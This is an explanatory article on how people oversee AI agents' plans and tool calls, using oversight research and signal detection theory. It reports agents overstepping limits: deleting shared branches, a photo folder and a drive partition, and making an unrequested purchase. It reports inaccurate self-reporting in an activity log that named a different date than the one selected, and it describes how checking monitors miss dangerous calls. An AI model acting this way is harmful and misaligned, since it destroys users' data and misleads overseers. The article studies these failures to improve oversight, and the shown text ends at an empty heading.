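# Human approval of AI agent plans and tool calls: what it misses and where it works best

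## What agents do and where people can check them

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to tools that let it carry out a task in many steps. The tools are ordinary programs such as a web browser, a database or a mail server. A language model produces only text, so to delete a file or send an email, it writes a request, known as a tool call, to a program that can. Each call names an operation and supplies its arguments, which are the values the operation needs, such as a date, an account number or a file path. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the program and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call.

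Tool calls can move money, destroy records and reach other people, so someone has to be responsible for them. That person is the agent's supervisor, whether they approve its work in advance, watch it or review it afterwards. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but its revision of 28 July 2026 lets application developers decide how that interaction works.

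### From a request to a tool call

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent software, describes the agent's work as a loop. The model receives a view of the current state, retrieves what it needs from memory, plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. Many systems also produce a written plan before the loop starts, so that a person can read it first.

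*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The user types a task, and the system drafts a list of steps in plain language. Each step has a title, a few details and the name of the component that will carry it out. To collect recent papers on computer-use agents, for example, the first step is to search arXiv by keyword and gather the papers' details, and the second is to write those details to a spreadsheet. The user can edit the steps and must accept them before the run begins. The system then works in rounds. In each round, the model assesses progress and writes a new instruction for one component, which turns it into clicks, searches or code. None of these instructions appeared in the plan the user accepted. If the plan stops fitting the situation, the system drafts a new one and returns it to the user.

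*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an assistant built for an experiment with 248 people. The model turns each main step of the plan into a single action "filled with parameters". For example, a step about an alarm becomes a call to `create_alarm`. The user sees the proposed action on a card and can let it proceed, send it back with a comment, or choose an action and fill in the values by hand.

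Many arguments are first specified at this late stage. Some cannot be known earlier, such as the papers a search will return or the reservation number a booking system has yet to issue. Others depend on conditions that may change, as when a product sells out and the agent needs a substitute. The agent could have worked out still others in advance, but plain-language plans tend to omit them to stay readable. Mozannar et al. considered writing plans as Python programs, which would have allowed more flexibility, but kept to plain sentences because users understand them more easily. He et al. did ask their participants to put all the necessary details into the plan, but the model still had to copy each detail correctly into a call.

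An agent may make an argument error, which is a tool call of the right kind with a wrong value in it. The receiving program will often accept such a call. It can check that a value is a date, for example, but it has no record of which date the user meant. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe such arguments as "valid but semantically wrong".

### An invented example

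In this invented example, an employee tells an agent on 4 December 2026 to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for two years. The agent's plan repeats the instruction, and the employee approves it. The agent then starts a run of 240 tool calls. Call 187 is the deletion, but the agent has set the cutoff date to 2025-12-04 instead of 2024-12-04, so the call would include accounts inactive for only one year. It would delete 9,400 accounts instead of the 3,100 the employee meant.

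The operation in call 187 matches the plan, the date is in the right format, and the agent has permission to delete accounts. But 6,300 customers would lose accounts they had used within the past two years. That makes it a consequential call, meaning one that would do serious or lasting damage if wrong. Suppose most of the other 239 calls are routine actions, meaning common calls that are within the scope of the task and easy to undo, such as running a query or saving a temporary file.

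### Where a person can stand

A person can check an agent at several points, and Zhu and Cai note that each gives different information and makes different demands on the person's time. The earliest is when the person sets the goal. The agent has not run yet, so there is no activity to check, but the person can decide what it may do at all. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also work. Some put a lot of work into this stage. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions and called it the most important asset. Others used the default settings.

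The next check is plan approval, in which a person accepts the agent's description of its steps before it starts. The plan shows the intended method and order of work, so a reader who knows the subject can catch a bad method. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. The user can correct that line of the plan, which is much easier than undoing the purchase.

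In action approval, a person accepts or refuses a single tool call before it runs. This is the first point at which the person can see the call's actual arguments, provided the screen displays them. Systems differ in how many calls require approval. Zhou and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers modes ranging from full autonomy to approval of every call. Magentic-UI requires approval for only some calls. Its developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling a page never does. For a button click, a second language model judges whether the user needs to review it.

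In monitoring, a person watches the agent's tool calls as they happen and can stop the agent. Magentic-UI supports this with a live view of the browser and a running list of actions, and it collapses the actions of each completed step to avoid overwhelming the user. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored their agents, and they skimmed when they did. The researchers suspect this is partly because the developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not apply to runs of several hours.

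Those developers talked most about inspecting the result. A finished product is easier to examine than a stream of calls, but it can look right and be wrong. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) constructed such cases in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They altered documented behaviour in software projects, for example by replacing an exact-match rule for scoring answers with a looser test of similar meaning, and kept only the alterations that the projects' existing tests did not catch. They add that in ordinary runs, the evidence about a choice is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. Some developers in the interview study skipped the search for that evidence. They reread the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, so their final check would also miss whatever the plan left out.

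Last, a person may investigate after something has gone wrong. The investigator knows what to look for and, if the harness has logged every tool call, can see more than anyone did at the time.

The table applies these positions to the invented case.

| Position | When | What the person can see of the error | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Before there is a plan | Nothing; the agent has not yet made it | Put the exact date in the request |
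| Plan approval | Before call 1 | Nothing; the plan reads "two years" | Reject or reword the plan |
| Action approval | Just before call 187 runs | The cutoff 2025-12-04, if the screen displays it | Refuse the call |
| Monitoring | As call 187 runs | The same date, while it stays on the screen | Stop the agent, if there is time |
| Inspecting the result | After call 240 | Perhaps a total of 9,400 deleted accounts | Restore accounts from a backup, if one exists |
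| Investigating an incident | After customers complain | The full log, including call 187 | Repair the damage and change the procedure |

### Control and notification

The last column separates control from notification. A person has control when their answer can still change what happens. If the agent takes an irreversible action before it asks, Zhu and Cai write, "the interaction is notification rather than control". This is true even if the message includes an approval button, such as an "OK" button beneath a report that 9,400 accounts are gone.

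*Agent-Native Applications*, a 2026 paper on building software around agents, describes a working control point as a review episode in which the system pauses the action, gives the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the reviewer's answer. The pause matters most because monitoring often lacks it, and a database can finish a deletion before the person watching has read about it. Zhu and Cai say the person should also be able to inspect the evidence, modify the plan, withdraw the agent's credentials and restore a safe state.

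An employee who hears about an action only afterward can still have real control if the action can be undone. If deleted accounts stay in a recycle bin for thirty days, for example, a message on the first day leaves time to restore them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as drafts, dry runs and moving files to a recycle bin. Conversely, a request made before the formal action can still come too late if the choice that mattered has already been made. Suppose the agent had emailed all 9,400 customers that their accounts were closed, and only then asked for permission to delete them. The employee could refuse the deletion, but 6,300 people would already have received a false notice. Zhu and Cai list such late requests among the ways approval fails, along with requests that are too frequent or too technical.

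### The claim about where people help most

In a review posted as a preprint in September 2026, Zhu and Cai argue that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error, while an operator who sees every tool call "may miss the one consequential call among hundreds". They suggest, based on their examples, that people are often most valuable at decision boundaries and anomalies, and less so at every routine action. A decision boundary is a point where the next action cannot be undone, or needs a choice or authority that the person has not yet given. An anomaly is an observation that differs from what people expected of the agent or its environment, such as a deletion three times as large as planned.

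At such points, the agent, or a program that checks it, has to pass the decision to a person, which is called escalation. It needs a threshold of expected harm or doubt above which to escalate. Zhu and Cai say that their examples do not establish the right threshold, especially where operators supervise many agents at once. How many agents one person can supervise effectively, known as the fan-out, is a separate question.

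The paper is a critical review of selected sources. It argues from examples, reports no experiment of its own, and does not estimate how common any failure is. Its passage on boundaries and anomalies rests on two cases: Magentic-UI and a set of laboratory demonstrations of the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's proposed common interface between agents and programmable equipment. In those demonstrations, an agent asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure, and experts had to help diagnose a physical failure. Both cases show people being useful at such moments, but neither compares those moments with other places where the same people could have spent their time. The paper calls for experiments that plant an error in an agent's work and measure whether the supervisor detects it.

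The claim about plans needs less evidence than the rest because it is nearly a matter of logic. Nobody can find a wrong value in a plan that does not contain it. The claim about seeing every call is about how people behave, and it may hold for some supervisors and screens but not others.

### Missing information and missing attention

The two failures have different causes. The employee who approved the plan lacked information. The date 2025-12-04 was not in the plan, so rereading it or having a colleague check it would not have revealed the date. An employee who approves each of the 240 calls has the date in front of them at call 187, but has already approved 186 others and may not be paying attention. One likely reason is approval fatigue, the loss of attention to what one is approving after many requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers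 that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

The usual measure of a supervisor's performance is the hit rate, the share of wrong calls they catch among those shown to them. It applies only to the second employee, because nobody showed the first employee a call. A second measure, the false alarm rate, is the share of correct calls that someone stops or flags. A supervisor who refused every call would catch call 187 but would also block the rest of the job.

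Fixing one failure can make the other worse. If the employee sees more calls, the missing date will be there, but it will be easy to overlook among 239 other calls. What the screen shows about each call matters as much as how many calls it shows. If it shows only a cutoff of 2025-12-04, the employee has to subtract two years from today's date and compare, and may well not bother when tired. A line stating that the call will delete 9,400 accounts requires no arithmetic, but it helps only if the employee has some idea that the number should be closer to 3,000.

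## Why approving a plan does not catch a wrong argument

When the employee in the invented example approved the plan, call 187 did not exist yet. The agent turned "two years" into a date only when it wrote the call. The argument against relying on plan approval follows from that order of events:

1. The same plan can lead to many different runs. In one, the agent sets the cutoff to 2024-12-04. In another, it sets the cutoff to 2025-12-04.
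2. The employee's verdict depends on the text of the plan and on what the employee already knows. Nothing in the run can influence it, because the run has not started.
3. The employee therefore gives the same verdict whether the date is going to be right or wrong.

Suppose 100 employees receive this plan and 10 of them reject it out of general caution. If the agent was going to write the wrong date, those 10 prevent a bad deletion, a hit rate of 10%. If it was going to write the right date, the same 10 prevent a good one, a false alarm rate of 10%. For any one plan and approver, the two probabilities are equal:

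P(reject | a wrong call would follow) = P(reject | a correct call would follow)

A check with this property separates good runs from bad ones no better than drawing lots.

The equation holds for a single plan, but plans differ in how much they leave open. A plan that says "delete old accounts" is more likely to lead to a wrong date than one that gives the cutoff, so an employee who sends vague plans back should see fewer wrong calls. Experience also helps. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about becoming more familiar with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right, which helps in deciding where it needs guidance. Reviewing plans this carefully prevents some errors but does not detect the ones that still occur.

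An approved plan can still lead to a wrong argument in two ways. Sometimes the plan leaves a value open. Another developer in the interviews gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T, where the plan can mention the break but omit its length, which the code needs. In other cases the plan settles the value and the agent gets it wrong afterwards, as with the cutoff date. A more detailed plan would fix the route, but it might not fix the deletion, because an agent can miscopy or miscalculate a value even when the instruction is clear.

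### What plan approval does catch

This reasoning applies only to errors that don't appear in the plan's text. Plan approval can catch a misunderstood goal, because the goal is usually written in the plan. If the agent plans to suspend the inactive accounts when the employee wanted them deleted, the employee can correct that line. A missing step is harder to spot, but someone who knows the work may well notice that the plan deletes thousands of accounts without making a backup.

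The developers in the interviews used planning mainly for decisions of this size. One told the agent which of several approaches was correct. Another asked it why it needed two classes or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way, and said it was better to settle a design up front than to change the code later. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined developers' discussions on Reddit and found that they also concentrated their effort on planning. This focus on planning makes sense for design, because a bad design affects everything built on it.

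### Six types of argument error

The table lists six types of argument error, with invented variations on the account-deletion job as examples. In each example, the employee could approve the plan and have no reason to regret it until the call ran.

| Type of error | What the plan reads | What the call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Delete the accounts from the test database | The name of the live database |
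| Wrong value | Delete accounts inactive for two years | A cutoff one year ago |
| Too wide a scope | Delete inactive accounts in region CA1 | A pattern that matches every region beginning with CA |
| Wrong unit | Delete accounts inactive for 24 months | The number 24, in a field that counts days |
| Omitted option | Delete the inactive accounts | No instruction to keep a recoverable copy, so the deletion is permanent |
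| Guessed value | Delete the accounts on the sales team's list | The file whose name looks most like a sales list |

The types overlap. Unlike the other labels, "guessed value" describes where a value came from rather than what is wrong with it, and a guess can turn out to be right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic treats this as dangerous because the user may have meant a different job, and the one the agent chose could have belonged to someone else. A plan would probably have read "find the user's job and cancel it". Approving it would have been reasonable because it matched what the user wanted, but would not have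 helped identify the right job.

In another example from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a software project. The agent listed the remote branches, which are stored on a server that colleagues may share, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The user did not specify local or remote branches, so a plan that repeated the request would not have made the scope clear.

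Anthropic also reports that an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and the "old branches" example appears to be based on that incident. The account is first-hand, from the company's own log, but it is only one line long. Anthropic does not report what the person had been shown, so it is unclear whether they had approved a plan, the command itself or neither.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder holding about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another, Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files, but deleted an entire drive partition. These accounts are second-hand, drawn from public incident databases and the press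 reports linked to them. In both, though, the agent did the damage by applying an ordinary request to the wrong target.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed a plain wrong value directly in *When Should Users Check?*, a study in which eight people supervised commercial agents. In a travel-booking task, the agent's activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Mismatches between the listed action and the real one were the most frequent agent error in that part of the study. This error is harder for a supervisor to spot than the cutoff date in call 187, which is visible in the call, because the step-by-step list gave the right date and only the screenshot showed the wrong one. A supervisor who relies on the agent's own description of its work can miss such an error before, during and after the run.

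### Using the plan as a record of the work

In interviews held in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified five developers who treated the plan as a faithful proxy for the agent's actual work when they reviewed it. One looked at the plan, raised any objections and otherwise left the agent alone: "I don't care what it does in between." Another found critiquing every step too slow and reorganised their whole way of working around the plan. They now settle the product requirements, then the technical specification, then a list of tasks that the model can "blindly follow".

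These developers have practical reasons for working this way, and a careful specification probably improves the result. But they are then using the plan both as the instruction and as evidence that the agent followed it. In the deletion example, the plan still correctly reads "two years" after call 240, so checking it would not reveal a wrong argument in that call.

One developer in the study instead checked everything: "I read every single line. I approve every single line." They were talking about code the agent had written, not plans or tool calls. They did this because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Someone who reads code this way sees the actual values, so if the cutoff date appeared in a script, this developer would at least have a chance to catch it.

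A person who reads everything still needs the knowledge to judge it. One of the five who relied on plans had also reviewed every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said the lines "looked legit" but admitted that they were no judge of Go. How closely people checked also depended on what was at stake, and some gave their agents freedom on prototypes that they would not have allowed on an established product. The interviews show that both habits exist among experienced users, but not how common either one is elsewhere or how many errors each lets through.

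### What happened when people approved plans in an experiment

In the plan-then-execute experiment by He and colleagues, participants recruited online each worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved and no real flights changed. The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they checked each action or left the agent to carry out the plan alone. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

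The initial plans were flawed in three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct in the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip). The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only to plans that met all the task's requirements and included all the necessary details. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

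Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task and the group. Trust was less of a mistake in the credit card task. That plan was imperfect, but the agent still completed the task correctly in 78% of the runs with no user involvement, so people had some reason to expect a correct outcome.

The currency task is a clearer failure. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it dropped one of the exchanges, and every run with the unedited plan failed. Plan approval ought to catch a missing step, and this flaw is close to one. The flaw was visible in the plan, the tutorial had explained the rule, and the screen had a button for splitting a step in two. Even so, most people did not catch it, and only 10% and 13% of runs came out right in the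 two groups that could edit the plan.

He and colleagues examined 717 runs whose plans had the top rating, so an expert reviewer would have had no reason to reject any of them. Even so, 235 of the runs produced a wrong result. In 48.9% of those failures, or about 115 runs, the agent chose the right operations but gave at least one of them a wrong value. In another 48.5%, it failed at some step to produce a valid action. It chose the wrong operation in only 2.6%, or about six runs.

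Most of the 235 failures probably came from the trip task. With no user involvement, the agent succeeded in 95% of runs on the alarm task and 98% on the flight task, but only 6% on the trip task. The trip plan was correct, but when the agent reached the step of selecting one of the suggested itineraries, it usually chose one that did not match the user's request. The failure rate of about a third therefore largely reflects one difficult task and one old model, and agents built on 2026 models would probably do much better. The type of failure seen in the trip task depends less on the model, because any agent that has to make a choice after approval can choose badly.

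For the trip, letting people check the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among participants who could not edit the plan. Most of the runs with checking still failed, even though participants had a chance to correct the agent's choice. Letting people edit the plan without checking the actions did not help, with a success rate of 3%.

Editing also made some good plans worse. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, the success rate without action checks fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan. Over all six tasks, the group that could both edit the plan and check the actions succeeded in 56% of runs, and the group that could do neither succeeded in 54%. The participants were paid to do tasks for a stranger, with a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result, and people might take more care with their own bank accounts. Still, the experiment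 provides little evidence that more work on the plan will make up for not seeing the calls.

### Writing every argument into the plan

One possible fix is to include the arguments in the plan. He et al. propose something similar, which is to show the agent's expected action beside each step so that people can see what their edits would do. In the deletion job, the line would read "delete accounts last used before 2025-12-04". The employee could compare that date with the two years they had asked for and correct it before anything ran.

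If the agent does this for the whole job, however, the plan becomes a list of 240 calls with the deletion on line 187. The employee now has the missing information, but also has as much to read as when approving every call. A complete list has some advantages over a series of requests, since the employee can search it for "delete" and read that line first. But participants in the experiment already struggled with much shorter plans. One called them "far, far too detailed", and another mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

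A plan often can't list every value, because the agent learns some of them, such as customers' email addresses, only during the run. For those steps, the plan can only give a description, such as "email the affected customers", which would be the same whether the agent later used the right addresses or the wrong ones.

Reviewers can also miss options that the agent left out. If the deletion program erases accounts permanently unless the caller asks for a recoverable copy, a line that lists only the cutoff date doesn't show that the choice exists. The software could print every default setting next to the arguments the agent chose, which would expose the omission but make each of the 240 lines longer.

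A correct date in the plan does not guarantee a correct date in the call, either. The agent could list 2024-12-04 in the plan, receive approval and then write 2025-12-04 in the call. Something similar happened in the roughly 115 runs where the plans had all the necessary details but the calls had wrong values. To prevent this, a program has to compare the call with the approved plan and block the call if the two differ.

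It is more practical to apply the idea only to the few calls that could do serious damage. The software can hold the agent to the approved arguments for those calls, and the rest of the plan can stay in plain language. Some developers reduce the gap by giving the agent smaller tasks instead. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the margin of error is very low when a function's parameters and the format of its result are already fixed, because the agent has little left to decide. Both approaches require more work from the person, who has to know beforehand which details matter.

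### Enforcing limits on arguments

The other reply is to let a program check the arguments, since it does not get tired. The person sets limits before the run, such as a spending ceiling, a list of permitted targets or a maximum number of deletions, and the software refuses any call that breaks them. Zhu and Cai argue for separate steps in which the model proposes an action, the harness decides whether to permit it, and the service that carries it out gives final authorisation. A limit then applies whether or not the agent has understood it.

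Suppose the agent in the deletion job makes a second error instead. It gets the date right but measures inactivity by each customer's last purchase rather than their last login. It would then delete 4,600 accounts: the 3,100 that the employee meant, plus 1,500 belonging to customers who still log in but have not bought anything for two years. The table shows how four limits would affect both errors.

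| Limit | Wrong date: 9,400 deletions | Wrong measure of activity: 4,600 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 deletions | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 5,000 deletions | Blocked | Allowed |
| Only the customer accounts database | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cutoff must be 2024-12-04 | Blocked | Allowed |

The 5,000 cap stops the original error without anyone checking the date. But to choose that number, the employee needs a rough idea of how many accounts the job should delete, perhaps from an earlier count. A cap of 3,200 would block both errors, but it would also block the correct job if the true number were slightly higher than expected, and the employee would have to deal with a false alarm.

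A cap catches an error only if its effect is large. If the agent entered 24 days instead of 24 months, the call would probably cover most of the company's customers and exceed any sensible cap. If the cutoff were wrong by two weeks, the call might cover only a hundred extra accounts, stay under the cap and wrongly delete them.

A list of permitted targets would stop the agent from deleting accounts in the wrong database, but not from using the wrong date in the right one. The rule that fixes the cutoff at 2024-12-04 is the strictest in the table, but it still allows the deletion based on purchases, because the date in that call is correct. The employee could add a rule about how to measure activity if they thought the agent might get it wrong.

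Limits also have to cover the whole run. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a result nobody would permit. If the cap of 5,000 applied to each call separately, the agent could delete all 9,400 accounts in two calls of 4,700.

A spending ceiling, like other caps, does not stop mistakes that fall below it. In a case recorded by Wang and colleagues, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The mistake was an unrequested purchase, not a wrong argument, but a $50 ceiling would have allowed it.

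A system can also check where a value came from. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews riskier calls in place of the user and is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic designed it to block the deletion in the "cancel my job" case because the user had not named the job. This catches a guessed target without needing anyone's attention, but unlike a fixed cap, it depends on a model's judgment of what the user authorised.

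That judgment can fail in a similar way to plan approval. When Anthropic examined dangerous calls that the checking model had let through, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned force-pushing, a command that can overwrite the project's history. In the deletion job, the employee asked for the deletion and gave the period of inactivity, so the request would look like clear consent. To catch the error, the checking model would have to calculate that two years before 4 December 2026 is not 2025-12-04.

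## Why a person shown every call can miss the one that matters

An employee asked to approve every call may not notice that something is off about the date in call 187, or may notice but decide that the doubt doesn't justify holding up the job. Psychologists separate these two failures with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes as a framework for studying how people detect errors by AI systems.

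### Suspicion and the criterion

The theory assumes that each call arouses some degree of suspicion in the supervisor. Wrong calls arouse more on average, but some correct calls arouse more than some wrong ones. Supervisors stop a call when their suspicion exceeds a threshold called the criterion. The lower the criterion, the less suspicion it takes to stop a call.

The gap between the average suspicion for wrong calls and for correct calls is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′ and measured in standard deviations. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of call. If k is the criterion, measured from the average correct call, then

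hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take a supervisor who catches 80% of wrong calls and stops 5% of correct ones. Their criterion is 1.64 and their sensitivity is 2.49. A clearer screen or a better knowledge of the job could raise d′, which allows more hits without more false alarms. A change of criterion moves both rates in the same direction. A supervisor who grows reluctant to stop calls will raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors, even if they can tell wrong calls from correct ones as well as before.

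### One wrong call in 240

In the deletion job, 239 calls are correct and one is wrong. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the supervisor stops about 12 of the correct calls. With a hit rate of 80%, they stop an average of 0.8 wrong calls per job. Only about 6% of their stops are right (0.8 out of 12.8), so they stop about 15 correct calls for every error they catch.

A supervisor who approved all 240 calls unread would make the right decision on 239 of them (99.6%), while one who read every call would be right on about 228 (95%). Judged by the share of correct decisions, reading makes the supervisor worse at the job. A needless stop also wastes a minute immediately, whereas a missed error may cause no trouble until a customer complains, perhaps to someone else. Day-to-day experience therefore encourages people to approve.

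If the supervisor raises the criterion, their stops become more accurate, but they also miss more errors. In the table, sensitivity stays at 2.49 and only the criterion changes.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Mistaken stops in 239 correct calls | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 48 | 2% |
| 5% | 80% | 12 | 6% |
| 1% | 56% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 0.2 | 53% |

To be right in about half of their stops, this supervisor would have to let through nearly three quarters of the wrong calls. That could be the wrong choice, because at the 5% setting, stopping calls is worthwhile overall if a missed error does more than 15 times as much harm as a needless stop. Losing 6,300 customers' accounts easily does that much harm, but the supervisor experiences every needless stop.

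When the agent makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the supervisor's stops are correct. If it made one error in 2,400 calls, the same supervisor would be right in fewer than 1% of their stops. Showing the supervisor only the most dangerous calls can raise that share. If a program picked out the ten most dangerous calls and the wrong one was among them, the same two rates would produce, on average, 0.8 correct stops and 0.45 mistaken ones, so 64% of stops would be correct.

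The arithmetic also means that a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The supervisor with the 80% hit rate would approve about 95% of the calls in this job, slightly more than the 93% of permission prompts that Anthropic reports Claude Code's users approve.

### Five causes of misses

The two rates, which these sums treat as fixed, change in practice with the task, the time of day and the person's history with the agent. The table lists five causes of misses, the pattern each would produce and the remedy that would follow.

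| Cause | What happens | When misses should increase | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prevalence effect | The person expects errors to be rare, so they search less or demand stronger evidence | When errors are rarer, even early in a session | Make errors more frequent among the calls shown |
| Vigilance decrement | Detection declines as the person keeps watch | Later in a session | Breaks and shorter shifts |
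| Habituation to prompts | The person responds less to a prompt each time it recurs | After many similar prompts | Fewer prompts, and a different look for unusual calls |
| Automation complacency | The person checks less because the agent has been reliable | After a long run without errors, especially if the person has other work | Experience of the agent's failures, and time set aside for checking |
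| Loss of skill | The person stops doing the work and forgets how to judge it | Over months or years | Regular practice without the agent |

Several of these effects probably act on the employee in the example at once. Moving the wrong date from call 187 to call 5 would remove most of the vigilance decrement and habituation, but the employee would still expect errors to be rare. If they caught the error at call 5 but missed it at call 187, a break might have helped, whereas it probably wouldn't if they missed the error in both places.

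### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how rarity affects detection in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half of the images, 16% when it appeared in one in ten, and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

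Later studies attribute most of this to the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants' criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The analysis also had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

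The shift was larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An employee approving calls gets similar feedback each time the agent carries on without trouble. But a laboratory program also reports misses, while a wrong deletion may go unnoticed for weeks. If anything, the employee has less reason than the participants to lower the criterion for reporting a problem.

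Call 187 is one in 240, or 0.4%, which is rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The frequency of each kind of item mattered, and errors in tool calls also come in several kinds. If one call in 240 were wrong and the errors fell equally into six types, each type, such as a wrong date, would appear about once in 1,440 calls, or 0.07%.

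An experiment by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, complicates the explanation. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers don't claim that it accounts for the whole effect, partly because so much earlier work points to a direct effect of rarity.

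The disagreement matters for a supervisor because a person whose mind has wandered isn't weighing the evidence against any criterion. Telling them to stop more calls would not help if they aren't reading the calls.

### Time on watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth began studying sustained attention in 1943, when the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. In his clock test, people watched a hand move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step, in sessions that could last more than two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, describes a robust decline in detection after the first half hour.

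Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, so reminding people to review each action carefully may be a weak safeguard. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals as a session goes on. In the early 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less able to detect one. One proposal to reconcile these findings is that reluctance matters more when events come slowly, and reduced ability to detect signals matters more when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate note that more recent work has questioned whether the ability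 to detect signals declines. Some people may stop looking for part of the session, which would lower both hits and false alarms. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater reluctance and reduced ability to detect signals.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in a vigilance test is brief, whereas the image in a screening task stays until the person moves on. A person monitoring an agent is closer to Mackworth's observers, since call 187 may scroll past while they look away. Action approval is closer to baggage screening because the call waits for an answer. An approver can still click without reading, but they cannot miss a call just by glancing away.

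### The habit of pressing "approve"

An approver who gives the same answer hundreds of times, often with the same key, may start pressing it before taking in the request. Fleck and Mitroff tested for such a reflex in searches for rare targets, where participants press the "absent" key over and over. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that participants missed fewer targets when they could correct an answer after giving it. Later studies found that this option made only a marginal difference when the search was hard.

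The result suggests that a short delay between approval and execution could be useful. An employee who approves call 187 by reflex and notices the date a moment later could withdraw the approval. The delay wouldn't help someone who never noticed the date. The experiment covers only part of habituation, because repetition may make people read prompts less carefully as well as approve them faster.

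*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents create these conditions by asking users to approve prompt after prompt to keep the work moving. It connects this to approval fatigue and quotes a user who complained that the process makes the loop "stultifying". Such accounts show that some people experience this fatigue, but not how many errors they miss because of it.

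### Relying on a reliable agent

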